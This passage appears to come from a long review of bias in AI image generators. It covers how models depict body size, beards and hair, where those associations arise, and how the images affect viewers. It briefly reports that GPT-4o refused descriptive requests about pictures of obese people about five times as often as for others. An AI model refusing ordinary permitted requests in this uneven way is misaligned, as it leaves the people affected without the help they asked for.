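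The labeller also did poorly on hair texture. In 96 cases, the human annotators chose neither "straight" nor "curly", for example because the hair was very short or slightly wavy. Gemini agreed with them in two of these cases. Classifiers trained on CelebA are no better suited to this, because the dataset's only texture labels are "straight hair" and "wavy hair", and annotators often disagree about what counts as wavy.

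Hair texture can distort counts of race, just as hair length distorts counts of gender. Porikli and Porikli include it among the characteristics people use to define race. A labeller might therefore hesitate to count a woman with straightened hair as Black, and the audit would then understate both the number of Black women and the share of them with straight hair. Naming the group in the prompt avoids this problem too. An auditor could ask for "a Black woman" and record how often her hair is natural, braided or straightened. The auditor could then ask for box braids or locs by name and have people who know those styles judge the results.

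Auditors use grey and thinning hair as signs of age. Porikli and Porikli's labellers used both, along with wrinkles and posture, to decide who was a senior, so their counts of seniors can't show whether the models give older people a realistic mix of hair. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly young adults, and models that do this will draw few grey or bald people.

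Generated images may show less grey hair on women than on men. Chakraborty and colleagues compared estimated ages in 80 combinations of occupation and model, and the women looked younger in 79 of them. The average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one model to 9.1 in another. Less grey hair could explain the gap, but so could smoother skin. CelebA's labels include "bald" and "grey hair", so auditors who already use classifiers trained on it could make a first count if people checked a sample.

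### Pink and purple hair

For queer and non-binary people, the evidence consists of examples without counts. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2025) cites an April 2024 report in *Wired* magazine that DALL-E 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's video generator Sora showed queer people in highly stereotyped ways, for instance with purple hair. The Canadian LGBTQ magazine *Xtra* criticised the AI-generated pictures in the Cass Review, a 2024 review of gender services for young people in England, for suggesting that all non-binary youth have short, pink hair.

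Some non-binary people dye their hair, and some do it partly to be recognised, so the fault is in giving everyone in the group the same hair, not in any single picture. A handful of published pictures are too few to show how often models do this, and newer models may do it less.

Most audits of gender would not detect it. Wan and colleagues found that most of the research they reviewed on gender bias did not consider non-binary people. Zhang's and Chakraborty's audits used only "man" and "woman" in their prompts, although Zhang and colleagues point out that their audit could include other genders. Porikli and Porikli gave their labellers the option "other", but the labellers chose it for only 2 percent of the people that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew for favourable attributes. Short hair is one of the listed signs of a man, and the lack of a beard is one of the listed signs of a woman, so the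 labellers may have classified many people with both by the shape of the face.

Prompts for non-binary people also expose a weakness in the rule that hair merely fulfils the user's request. Under that rule, a model that gave every non-binary person pink hair would not count as biased, because the hair signals the gender that the user named. An auditor would notice the repetition by recording the colour, length and style of hair in 100 pictures of "a non-binary person".

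## Where do the associations come from?

An image model can draw lazy people as fat without anyone having programmed it to. The link could enter when photographers choose whom to show, when people write captions for websites, when developers filter the training pictures, when the model turns words into a picture, when developers tune it to people's tastes, or when a language model rewrites the prompt. Researchers have tested most of these stages for gender or race but have hardly tested them for weight, beards or hair, so explanations of those stereotypes rely heavily on inference.

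### Photographs and captions

Pictures on the web are a skewed sample of how people look. Advertisers hire thin models, people post flattering photographs of themselves, and picture agencies stage scenes to illustrate words like "laziness". If the agencies often cast a fat person on a couch, an image generator trained on their pictures will associate the word with fat people.

The best evidence that models pick up such pairings concerns gender. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find about 200 million people in some 400 million captioned web pictures and label their apparent gender and race. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in pictures captioned with that word to the share in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, which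 were trained on LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind. The correlation was 0.80, which means a linear fit accounted for about 64 percent of the variation between words.

This means that the more often captions containing a word accompany pictures of men, the more men the model tends to generate for that word. It doesn't mean the data caused 64 percent of the bias, because the results of a model that exaggerated every imbalance could fit a straight line just as well.

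The study didn't cover weight, and its results for race were inconclusive because few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. It does suggest one origin for the bearded "terrorist" faces. When captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of Middle Eastern people in the pictures was about three times as high as in the whole collection. Girrbach and colleagues also generated a written description of each person, and their published examples mention hair. Researchers could search these descriptions for beards and hair length without labelling any pictures.

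Captions can add a skew of their own, because people tend to mention unusual features and leave out ordinary ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of women, 100 of whom are fat, and the captions mention body size for 60 of those 100 and for nobody else. The prompt "a woman" resembles the 940 captions that don't mention size, and only 40 of the pictures with those captions show a fat woman. The model could therefore learn to show a fat woman about 4 percent of the time, even though 10 percent of the women in the collection are fat.

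The model would learn what "a fat woman" looks like from the other 60 pictures. If many of them came from articles about diets and disease, the model might draw fat women looking glum, which would fit Sobey's finding of fewer positive expressions. The same could happen with "a bearded man" or "a woman with short hair". Testing this idea would require counting how often web captions mention these features when the pictures show them.

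Some developers now use vision-language models to write captions, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, according to Doh and colleagues. A model that described everyone's body and hair would remove the skew in the example, but it might add prejudices. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* found that the words these models produced about fat people included "gluttonous", "overeating" and "clumsy". Training on such captions would teach an image model the stereotype directly.

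### Filters for safety and beauty

Before training, developers remove pictures that they consider unsafe or ugly. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that filters for sexual content removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. OpenAI suggests that the web may contain more sexualised pictures of women and that the filter may have learned a bias of its own. It then relaxed its broad filters and relied more on narrow ones.

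For weight, the nearest evidence comes from filters on finished pictures. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that "an obese person" was among the most heavily censored prompts it tested, and that two Stability AI systems, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Image Ultra, classified their own pictures for this prompt as not safe for work. A similar filter on training data might delete ordinary photographs of fat people, but the study didn't test that.

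Filtering pictures by beauty could have a similar effect. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the widely used LAION aesthetic predictor scores a picture without using its caption. The score therefore doesn't reflect whether a plain portrait is exactly what the caption describes. If the predictor gives glamorous people higher scores, a cut-off will remove a larger share of the pictures of everyone else.

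### From words to numbers

The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, may already contain the association. Many image models use an encoder from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions. Girrbach and colleagues compared gender imbalances in the captions with those in a CLIP model. A linear relationship between the two accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures.

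In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models from 2023 to 2025. The Chinese model Kolors showed women in 46.2 percent of its pictures for an English prompt that didn't mention gender, but in only 0.3 percent for an equivalent Chinese prompt. Since the same model generated both sets, the default gender must depend on how it connects words with pictures. Wei and colleagues suggest that Chinese captions for "person" may have accompanied more pictures of men, or that the developers balanced the output only for English.

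A word can also affect something it doesn't describe. In an example from OpenAI, a woman plays the violin beside a man playing the guitar. Calling the guitarist "Asian" made the violinist look Asian too, but calling him "African" didn't change her in the same way. "Lazy" may influence body size in a similar way, but these tests covered only gender and ethnicity.

### How a modest skew becomes a near-total one

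Guidance, the step that exaggerates the difference between predictions with and without the prompt, can turn a small skew into a large one. For a feature that is either present or absent, its effect is roughly:

guided odds = overall odds × (odds with prompt ÷ overall odds)^λ

The odds are the share of pictures with the feature divided by the share without it. Suppose 40 percent of people in the training pictures have long hair, and 70 percent of those captioned "a woman" do. The overall odds are 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67, and the odds with the prompt are 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33, which is 3.5 times as high. When λ is 3, the guided odds are 0.67 × 3.5³, or about 28.6 to 1. About 97 percent of the women drawn then have long hair.

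The table applies the rule to this and three other invented cases. All numbers are percentages.

| Feature and prompt | All training pictures | Pictures with this caption | Output, λ = 3 | Output, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair, "a woman" | 40 | 70 | 97 | 99.7 |
| Fat, "a lazy person" | 10 | 20 | 56 | 87 |
| Fat, "a person" | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Fat, "a diligent person" | 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

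The third row may matter most for defaults. Fat people are only slightly rarer in pictures captioned "a person" than in the whole collection, yet strong guidance cuts their share by more than half. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the captioned pictures from the rest, so it can shrink even a majority group if that group is less common in the captioned pictures.

Real models follow this rule only approximately, because they apply guidance in many small steps to a whole picture at once. *Don't Play Favorites* (2023) offers some support from a related method, in which stronger steering by a classifier concentrated the output on more typical pictures. The paper measured overall typicality, so it doesn't show what happens to bodies or hair. Anyone with an openly available model could test this by keeping the prompts and seeds fixed, changing λ, and counting fat people or women with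 short hair.

### Does a model only mirror its data?

Developers can defend a biased model by saying that it only mirrors its training data. Researchers often reply that models make the imbalance worse, and *Debias Anything* (2026) opens with this claim about diffusion models. Neither view fully explains the results of a comparison by AlDahoul and colleagues. In a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, which they identify as Stable Diffusion XL's training data, 63 percent were White and half were male. When they prompted the model with "a photo of a person" 10,000 times, 47 percent of the people in the images were White and 65 percent were male.

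Gaps of 15 points are too large to be due to chance in samples this size. If the sample represents the training data, the model didn't match that data on either measure. Nor did it simply exaggerate the majority, since the largest racial group made up a smaller share of its images. Guidance could produce this result if pictures captioned "person" showed a smaller share of White people and a larger share of men than the rest.

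But the sample may be the wrong baseline. AlDahoul and colleagues drew pictures at random from a high-resolution part of LAION-5B and kept those whose captions contained "face", "person", "child", "woman" or "man". A picture captioned "woman" nearly always shows one, so the sample's gender balance depends heavily on how often captions use "woman" and "man". That balance is weak evidence about what the model learned from "person". Girrbach and colleagues, who didn't select captions this way, found that about 55 percent of the people with a gender label in LAION-400M were men. With that figure as the baseline, the gap for men would be 10 points instead of 15.

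The comparison doesn't settle the question for body size, because AlDahoul and colleagues cropped the training pictures to the face and recorded only race and gender. The share of fat people in the data is therefore unknown, and a model whose output differs from its data on race could still match it on weight. Fat people may already have been rare in DALL-E 3's training pictures, or they may have disappeared at a later stage.

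Girrbach and colleagues have published the boxes that their software drew around each person's visible body. Labelling body size in 2,000 randomly chosen boxes that show most of the body would give the share of fat people to within about 2 percentage points. That share would be a baseline for models trained on similar web pictures, but not for DALL-E 3, because OpenAI describes that model's training data only as a mixture of public and licensed sources.

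### Tuning to people's tastes

After the main training, many developers tune a model on human preferences. People choose the better of several pictures, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the image model so that its pictures get higher scores from the reward model. If people tend to choose the picture with the slimmer person, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to pictures of slim people.

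Abdel Magid and colleagues tested which pictures reward models score highly by repeatedly adjusting a picture's starting noise to raise its score. They started with pictures of people from particular groups and used prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender. With ImageReward and HPS, two reward models trained on human rankings, software classified more than 80 percent of the pictures of Black people as White after the adjustment. With ImageReward, more than 39 percent of the pictures of women became pictures of men. In a separate test, using a third reward model, PickScore, increased the rate of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

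These tests changed individual pictures, not the image models, so ordinary tuning may have weaker effects. They still indicate which way the scores shift images. For video generators, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) also examined how gender and ethnicity biases pass from human choices into reward models.

Reward models could teach image generators to associate body size with character, as well as to prefer thin people in general. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that one reward model, VQAScore, ranked White people above Black people when the description was positive and below them when it was negative. A reward model with a similar bias about weight would give a picture a higher score for "a lazy person" if the person in it was fat. Neither study tested this. An auditor could do so by having the model score pairs of pictures that differ only in body size against both "a lazy person"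 and "a diligent person".

### Did prompt rewriting shape the DALL-E 3 results?

In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 expanded vague requests, so DALL-E 3 often received a longer prompt than the one the user had typed. The instructions for GPT-4, quoted in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, were to describe every part of the picture in concrete detail and to write more than three sentences.

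A language model with such instructions will often choose people's hair, and sometimes their bodies. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model added a Filipino man with "curly dark hair" and a white woman with "straight blonde hair" to a scene about tiny potato kings. OpenAI had tuned the rewriting to vary gender and race because the pictures its early users generated showed mostly young white women. The tests it describes for rewriting cover gender and race but not body size. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that DALL-E 3 defaults to conventional ideals of beauty. One of its examples used a prompt for a person with "a fit and healthy body type". This looks like a rewritten prompt, but OpenAI doesn't give the original request.

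Warren and colleagues generated their images through DALL-E 3's programming interface, which OpenAI says could have different safeguards from ChatGPT. The interface also rewrote at least some prompts. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a developer's January 2024 complaint about a request for a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities.

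The blocked requests in Warren's audit succeeded when repeated, which also hints at prompt rewriting. A filter that applied a fixed rule to the submitted words alone would have blocked the same prompt every time. Something probably changed between attempts, either the rewritten prompt or the picture.

Rewriting could therefore have shaped the audit's results in two ways. Given "photo of a person who is lazy", a language model might describe someone sprawled on a couch with snacks, and the image model might then depict that person as fat. Or the language model might write "overweight" itself. The audit describes what users of the interface received, but it can't show from the pictures alone which model supplied the stereotype.

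Prompt rewriting probably doesn't fully explain such links, because Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has no built-in rewriting step, also drew more overweight people for unfavourable attributes than for favourable ones. Auditors of newer OpenAI systems can check the effect of rewriting more directly, since the current interface returns the rewritten text in the "revised_prompt" field, according to Popular AI. They could count how often that text mentions body size, then give the original and rewritten prompts to a model that doesn't rewrite them.

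### Is attractiveness the common thread?

Attractiveness might explain several of the stereotypes. If a model has learned to draw people described in positive terms as attractive, and it draws attractive people as slim, then "diligent" will produce thinner people than "lazy" even without a specific link between laziness and weight. The model might also draw attractive women with long hair and attractive men with neat stubble.

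Doh and colleagues tested the first part of this idea with their 26,400 faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Each prompt asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White man or woman. It used one of ten adjectives, such as "attractive", "unattractive", "intelligent" or "unhappy", or no adjective at all. Each model made 200 pictures per combination. The researchers cropped the pictures to the face, converted them into embeddings with two different networks, and calculated:

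score = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

A positive score means that a set of faces was closer to the attractive ones. In both models, faces for "happy", "intelligent", "sociable" and "trustworthy" generally fell on the attractive side, and faces for their opposites fell on the unattractive side. Every score was statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men.

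The links were weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. On a second measure, attractive faces correlated more closely with faces for positive words than with faces for negative ones. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, using CLIP embeddings, the difference in correlation ranged from 0.013 for White women to 0.084 for Asian women. In the newer model, it was between 0.05 and 0.07 for women of all three groups and for White men. Comparing 200 faces with 200 others gives 40,000 pairs, but many share a face, so the pairs aren't independent and the test overstates the certainty of the result.

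When prompts had no adjective, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced faces that were closer, by the CLIP measure, to the unattractive set than to the attractive one. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, women's faces were closer to the attractive set, but men's were still closer to the unattractive one. The newer model also drew younger people. Doh and colleagues connect this with stricter filtering of the training pictures, which is plausible, but Stability AI also changed the model's design, size and captions.

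Closeness to "attractive" faces may partly reflect age, expression or make-up, which the embeddings also capture. For example, a happy face may resemble an attractive one because both are smiling. The study supports a link between praise and attractiveness, but not a further link to a slim body, because it didn't measure weight, beards or hair.

Wei and colleagues examined emotions instead of character. They asked eight models, four Western and four Chinese, for a portrait of a person with one of six emotions or none, and collected 56,000 faces. Software estimated age, gender, race and attractiveness. It rated 3.4 percent of the faces from the neutral prompt as low in attractiveness. The share was 4 percent for happy faces, 17 percent for angry ones, 21 percent for sad ones, 27 percent for fearful ones and 46 percent for disgusted ones.

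Age explains much of the result for anger. The share of people aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5 percent in neutral pictures to 53.8 percent in angry ones. Even when the prompt was neutral, the software rated 18.1 percent of middle-aged faces as unattractive, compared with 2.4 percent of young ones. If each age group had kept its neutral rate, the change in age alone would have raised the share of faces rated unattractive from 3.4 to about 11 percent, a little over half of the actual increase.

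Facial expressions may explain some of the rest. A wrinkled nose and a curled lip make most people look less attractive. Wei and colleagues checked the attractiveness software on 800 faces generated from prompts containing "attractive" or "plain", but that check doesn't show how the software handles grimaces. They say their study can't identify the cause, but they consider training data the most likely one because Western and Chinese models shifted in similar ways.

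The results on weight give mixed support to the idea that attractiveness alone explains the associations. DALL-E 3 drew thinner people for a wide range of positive words, which fits. But if the models also drew unattractive people as fatter, negative emotions should produce heavier people, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 they didn't. DALL-E 3 also drew fat people mainly for a few words, such as "gluttonous" and "lazy", which suggests links with particular scenes. Beards fit the idea poorly too, since stubble was more common on attractive men and goatees on unattractive ones. Attractiveness may therefore explain a mild general preference for thin people, while "lazy" has a separate link to fat bodies and "terrorist" to beards.

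An auditor could separate the two accounts by holding attractiveness fixed and comparing images of "an unattractive lazy person" with images of "an unattractive diligent person". If the lazy people were still fatter, attractiveness couldn't be the whole explanation. Using "attractive" in both prompts would be less informative, because the model might draw no fat people for either. The auditor should set attractiveness through the prompt rather than rely on a program's rating, since the program may rate fat people as unattractive.

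The same pictures could show whether the cues change together. Under the single-factor account, replacing "unattractive" with "attractive" should change body size, facial hair and hairstyle, and then replacing "lazy" with "diligent" should have little further effect. If the links are separate, "lazy" might change body size but not beards or hair length, and "terrorist" might add beards without making anyone heavier.

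## What do the images do to those who see them?

Stereotyped pictures matter partly because viewers may treat them as information about the world. AlDahoul and colleagues tested this for beards by showing people six generated pictures of Middle Eastern men and then asking what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they filed their plan in advance.

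### Six men with beards

One set of pictures, from Stable Diffusion XL, showed six bearded men. The other set, from a version of the model that the researchers had retrained to vary its faces, showed six men with different amounts of facial hair. The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. Another 135 people answered the question without seeing any pictures. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language.

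People who saw the six bearded men gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures, and people who saw the varied set gave lower ones. AlDahoul and colleagues charted the answers without stating the averages, so the size of these shifts is hard to judge. They calculated that they needed 135 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but they don't state how many people saw each set. The evidence on beards may be slightly weaker than their summary suggests, because the chart marks one of the comparisons between groups as not statistically significant.

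The comparison with people who saw no pictures has a weakness, because everyone who saw pictures had to describe each man's age, skin tone and facial hair before giving an estimate. Noting a beard six times in a row could raise someone's estimate just by drawing attention to beards. Comparing the two picture groups is fairer, since both answered the same questions. A control group can also look at unrelated pictures. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used 100 generated pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of them White men, and showed its control group 100 fractal patterns.

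AlDahoul and colleagues treat higher estimates as more biased and lower ones as less biased, but they didn't compare either with the actual share of bearded men. If the true share were 60 percent and people who saw no pictures guessed 50, the bearded set could have made guesses more accurate. The experiment shows that the pictures changed people's estimates, but it doesn't show that the varied set made them more accurate.

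The team ran three similar experiments. Participants estimated that more Middle Eastern women cover their heads after seeing pictures of six women with head coverings, and fewer when three of the six showed their hair. Pictures also shifted estimates of how many accountants, tailors and mathematicians are men. But pictures of six White chefs, dietitians or journalists didn't significantly change estimates of how many people in those jobs are White.

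Whether participants believed the pictures came from AI or an artist made no significant difference in any of the four experiments, so they apparently didn't discount pictures they thought were AI-made. However, neither label presented the pictures as photographs of real people, which viewers might trust more. The experiments therefore can't show whether an AI label would weaken the effect of a picture that people would otherwise take for a photograph.

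A guess made minutes after seeing six pictures is also weak evidence of lasting belief. People asked for a number often rely on examples fresh in their minds, and the effect may wear off by the next day. But seeing such pictures every week for years could have a larger effect than seeing six once. Researchers could test whether the effect lasts by asking the same people again a month later without mentioning the pictures.

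The estimates also do not show how people treat bearded men. Someone can believe that 80 percent of Middle Eastern men have beards without thinking worse of them. The belief becomes more harmful if they also link beards with terrorism, as some models' pictures do. To test how people treat bearded men, researchers would have to ask participants to make a decision, such as whom to stop in a simulated airport check.

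### Thin bodies in the feed

For body size, the main concern is that viewers will compare themselves with the people in the pictures. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026), the BBC reported on 4 October 2026 that Mia Perumal, a 19-year-old student at Cardiff University, had seen more and more very thin AI-generated people in her social media feeds over the past year. Perumal, who has recovered from an eating disorder, had also seen girls as young as 12 ask in the comments how to get such a body. This suggests that the pictures reach children and that some believe they are real, but one person's feed can't show how common such pictures are.

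*Filtering Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which 296 women who regularly used social media rated ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female influencers. The researchers told some of the women, chosen at random, that AI was used to make the pictures. Afterwards, both groups were less satisfied with their bodies on two separate measures, and chance alone would produce drops like these less than once in 1,000 tries.

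The experiment can't show that the women's satisfaction fell because the images were AI-generated, since no group looked at photographs of real influencers or at pictures without people. Answering questions about their bodies could also have lowered it, regardless of the images. But such questions don't always have this effect. *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery* measured satisfaction before and after three groups of about 100 women looked at pictures, and satisfaction didn't fall in any group.

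For the master's thesis *Examining How Viewing AI-Images Affects Body Dissatisfaction in Female College Students*, Kaplan (2025) assigned 125 psychology students to view one of four kinds of picture: celebrities, AI-generated celebrities, travel scenes or AI-generated travel scenes. The four groups did not differ significantly in body dissatisfaction or in how much they compared their appearance with others'.

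Kaplan notes that the groups were small. With about 31 women in each, a simple test would have a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it were at least roughly 0.7 standard deviations, and a brief look at some pictures may well have a smaller effect. The thesis also found no significant difference between celebrities and travel scenes, where a difference would be most expected. It is therefore weak evidence either that AI-generated bodies are harmless or that they are no worse than photographs.

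Longer exposure may change how people judge other bodies more than how they feel about their own. PsyPost's *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn't alter women's body satisfaction* describes a week-long experiment with ordinary photographs. Women who repeatedly viewed underweight bodies came to judge fewer bodies as underweight and more as overweight, and viewing overweight bodies had the opposite effect. Neither group's satisfaction with their own bodies changed. But when the women shaped a computer figure into their ideal body, those who had seen underweight bodies tended to make it thinner.

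If generated pictures work the same way, a model that almost never draws fat people could make average bodies look heavy, so viewers would regard more people as fat. This could expose more people to weight stigma, but that last step is speculative because none of these experiments measured prejudice against fat people. An experiment could test it by showing one group the usual thin figures and another a realistic mix of generated bodies, then asking both to judge the same real people of different sizes.

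### Idealised pictures of oneself

Some people also see idealised AI bodies with their own faces. For Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026, but the bodies may not be* (2026), a reporter asked ChatGPT to make them look slimmer in a photograph. The result still looked like the reporter and showed no obvious signs of editing. People may find a comparison with such a picture harder to dismiss than a comparison with a stranger, since the person in it has their own face, hair and height.

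*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a review of eight studies, links idealised versions of oneself to distress about appearance. Realistic images, and images that changed people without idealising them, had neutral or protective effects. This suggests that the harm comes from idealisation rather than from AI itself. But eight studies with differing methods are limited evidence, and they also covered augmented reality, such as live video filters.

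*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* surveyed 302 children in Mexico. Average body satisfaction was 3.0 among the children with the least exposure to generative AI, 2.7 in the middle group and 2.1 among those with the most. The survey measured exposure and satisfaction at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Children who already disliked their bodies may have been more eager to make improved pictures of themselves. Age could also explain the link, if older children used AI more and liked their bodies less.

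The study reports that exposure accounted for 9 percent of the variation in satisfaction, but its group averages and standard deviations imply about 17 percent. The direction of the association is the same either way, but its size is uncertain.

### Do labels protect viewers?

In *Filtering Trust*, knowing about AI's role did not significantly reduce the drop in body satisfaction. If knowing had no effect, a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed would still occur by chance about 12 percent of the time on one measure and 69 percent on the other. A small benefit is still possible, but the informed women's satisfaction also fell. Knowing also made their trust in technology fall more steeply.

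This fits older research on ordinary Instagram photographs, which found that women's body satisfaction fell whether or not a caption mentioned editing. People may compare themselves with a body before they think about where the image came from. Perumal similarly told the BBC that "eating disorders don't really listen to rationality" (quoted in SmarterArticles).

Many viewers never see a label identifying an image as AI-generated. According to Axios, Meta lets users identify their own AI content and sometimes detects it automatically, while TikTok encourages creators to label such content and may add labels itself. Pictures that are probably AI-generated still appear unlabeled on both companies' platforms. A label can also be easy to miss. According to SmarterArticles, an advertisement for the clothing brand Guess in the August 2025 issue of American *Vogue* disclosed in small print at the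 edge of the page that its model was AI-generated.

Showing people what an unedited body looks like may work better than warning them. *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026) reports an experiment with 265 women in which posts pairing an idealised picture with an unedited one raised the women's appreciation of their bodies. The format doesn't transfer easily to AI-generated influencers, because an invented person has no unedited photograph. A platform could show real people of various sizes next to the generated figure, but that would be a different intervention and need its own test.

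### How viewers judge other people

Generated faces can also affect people who never see them, by changing how viewers judge those people. In a preregistered experiment, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* asked 570 adults in the United States to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Each participant rated twelve test candidates, all shown with photographs of real people. Eight other profiles were mixed in, and their pictures depended on the participant's group: ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or attractive AI-generated faces. The written qualifications were the same in every group.

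The table compares how the three groups rated the same twelve real candidates.

| Faces on the other eight profiles | Real candidates advanced to interview | Effect on hireability rating | Effect on trustworthiness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% | – | – |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% | −0.15 points | −0.17 points |

Participants who saw the AI-generated faces advanced about five fewer real candidates in every hundred. They also rated the AI-generated candidates slightly more hireable and trustworthy than other participants rated the real people on the matching profiles, so a general dislike of applications with artificial faces probably doesn't explain the effect. The most likely explanation is contrast, in which an ordinary face seems worse after a very attractive one. But the AI-generated faces also differed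 from the photographs in polish and demographic mix, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

The researchers chose very attractive AI-generated faces, which human raters had scored an average of 2.76 points above the real ones on a scale from 1 to 7. In the accompanying audit, the average gap between generated faces and photographs ranged from 0.34 to 2.06 points, depending on the generator, so ordinary output would probably have a weaker effect. The retouching was very light, so its null result shows only that this mild version had no detectable effect, not that retouched photographs are harmless.

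The experiment tested only faces. A similar contrast could disadvantage fat applicants if recruiters often saw generated images of slim people in training material or advertisements. Researchers could test this with full-length pictures that vary body size but keep facial attractiveness constant.

### When the viewer is a machine

AI models also take pictures of people as input, for instance to write captions or help users choose a photograph. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* tested whether a person's appearance changes what these models write. It used about 171,000 generated pictures, grouped into sets that each show the same kind of person in the same setting, such as a doctor in a hospital, but vary two attributes, such as gender and body size. If a model's description becomes more insulting only when the doctor is fat, the doctor's body size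 is the most likely cause.

The researchers gave the pictures to five openly available models and part of the collection to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gathered over 57 million responses. One prompt asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics, and another told the model to pretend to be the person and describe itself. Software then scored each response for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculated for each set:

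toxicity gap = highest toxicity score in the set − lowest toxicity score in the set

If a model's responses to three pictures of a doctor score 0.05, 0.08 and 0.45 for toxicity, the gap between the highest and lowest is 0.40, and an auditor can check which picture caused it. Most gaps in the study were small, but in the sets that varied gender and physical characteristics, pictures of obese people accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the most toxic responses from the five open models.

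Part of this may come from how toxicity is scored. A model asked for keywords about someone's characteristics may answer with words such as "fat", and toxicity software may score that word as an insult even when the model uses it as a plain description. Howard and colleagues report substantial agreement between the software and human raters, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because many raters would also consider the word rude.

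A separate analysis of the vocabulary avoids that problem to some extent. It looked for words that appeared more often than expected with each group, using:

association = log(share of the group's descriptions with the word ÷ share of all descriptions with the word)

If "lazy" appeared in 3 percent of the descriptions of fat people and 1 percent of all descriptions, the ratio would be 3, which is a positive association. GPT-4o then picked out the words that could reinforce a stereotype, and human checkers confirmed about 82 percent of its choices. This method produced the words already mentioned, such as "lazy" and "unmotivated", which are judgements of character that nobody could make from a person's body.

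The pictures themselves may also introduce error. The method assumes that the generator changed only the attributes named in the prompt, but Sobey found that pictures of larger people had fewer positive expressions and more anomalies. If the fat doctor also looked gloomier than the thin one, a model might write "unmotivated" because of the expression. The researchers confirmed some of their results on real photographs, but these were labelled by gender, ethnicity and age, not body size.

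GPT-4o's responses were less toxic than those of the open models, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. When asked for keywords describing a picture, it refused for 4 to 6 percent of the pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. Howard and colleagues suggest that a filter may have blocked toxic text that GPT-4o had already produced. A fat person who wanted help with a portrait would therefore have been more likely to get no answer.

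These results date from 2024 and may not hold for current models. The 2026 facial hair estimates described earlier show that newer models still associate facial features with character. Repeating the weight test on current models would be simple because the pictures already exist, but it should include a check that the fat and thin versions have similar expressions.

### Generated pictures as training data

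Generated pictures end up on the web, where developers may collect them to train new models. AlDahoul and colleagues, who were trying to reduce bias, provide some evidence of how this could affect those models. They used Stable Diffusion XL to draw people of a specified race and gender in 21 professions, then retrained the model on those pictures with captions that left out race and gender. The caption for a picture of a Black woman working as a doctor, for example, mentioned only a doctor. They did this separately for twelve combinations of race and gender, and the changes carried over to professions outside the retraining set.

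The result shows that a model can learn a new default from generated pictures whose captions don't mention the trait. The same could happen by accident if many pictures of thin people circulated with captions such as "a woman at work". But the researchers retrained each version only on generated pictures of one group, while a web collection would mix generated pictures with real ones.

The guidance rule from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the mixture of real and generated pictures matters. In the earlier example, fat people make up 8 percent of the people in real pictures captioned "a person" and 10 percent of those in all training pictures, and λ is 3. The table shows the share of fat people that successive models would draw if, after the first model, generated pictures replaced a quarter or all of the "a person" pictures and the overall share stayed at 10 percent.

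| Model | A quarter generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Second | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Third | 3.2% | 0.01% |
| Fourth | 3.1% | nearly 0 |

When a quarter of the pictures are generated, the share of fat people falls for a few rounds and then settles at about 3 percent, because the real pictures keep supplying them. When all the pictures are generated, fat people disappear almost at once. A feature that is more common than average in the captioned pictures, such as long hair for "a woman", would become more common instead. The numbers are invented and the rule is simplified, but they suggest that reusing generated pictures can deepen a stereotype without making it worse indefinitely.

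The effect would also depend on which pictures people post. If users mostly share the slimmest and most polished results, the web will contain a narrower range of bodies than the models produce. If they reject stereotyped pictures and post the more varied ones, retraining could widen the range. Developers can also leave generated pictures out of the training data if they can identify them. Labels could help them do this even if they do little for viewers' body image, but unlabelled pictures on social media would still get through.

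## Can the portrayals be corrected, and towards what?

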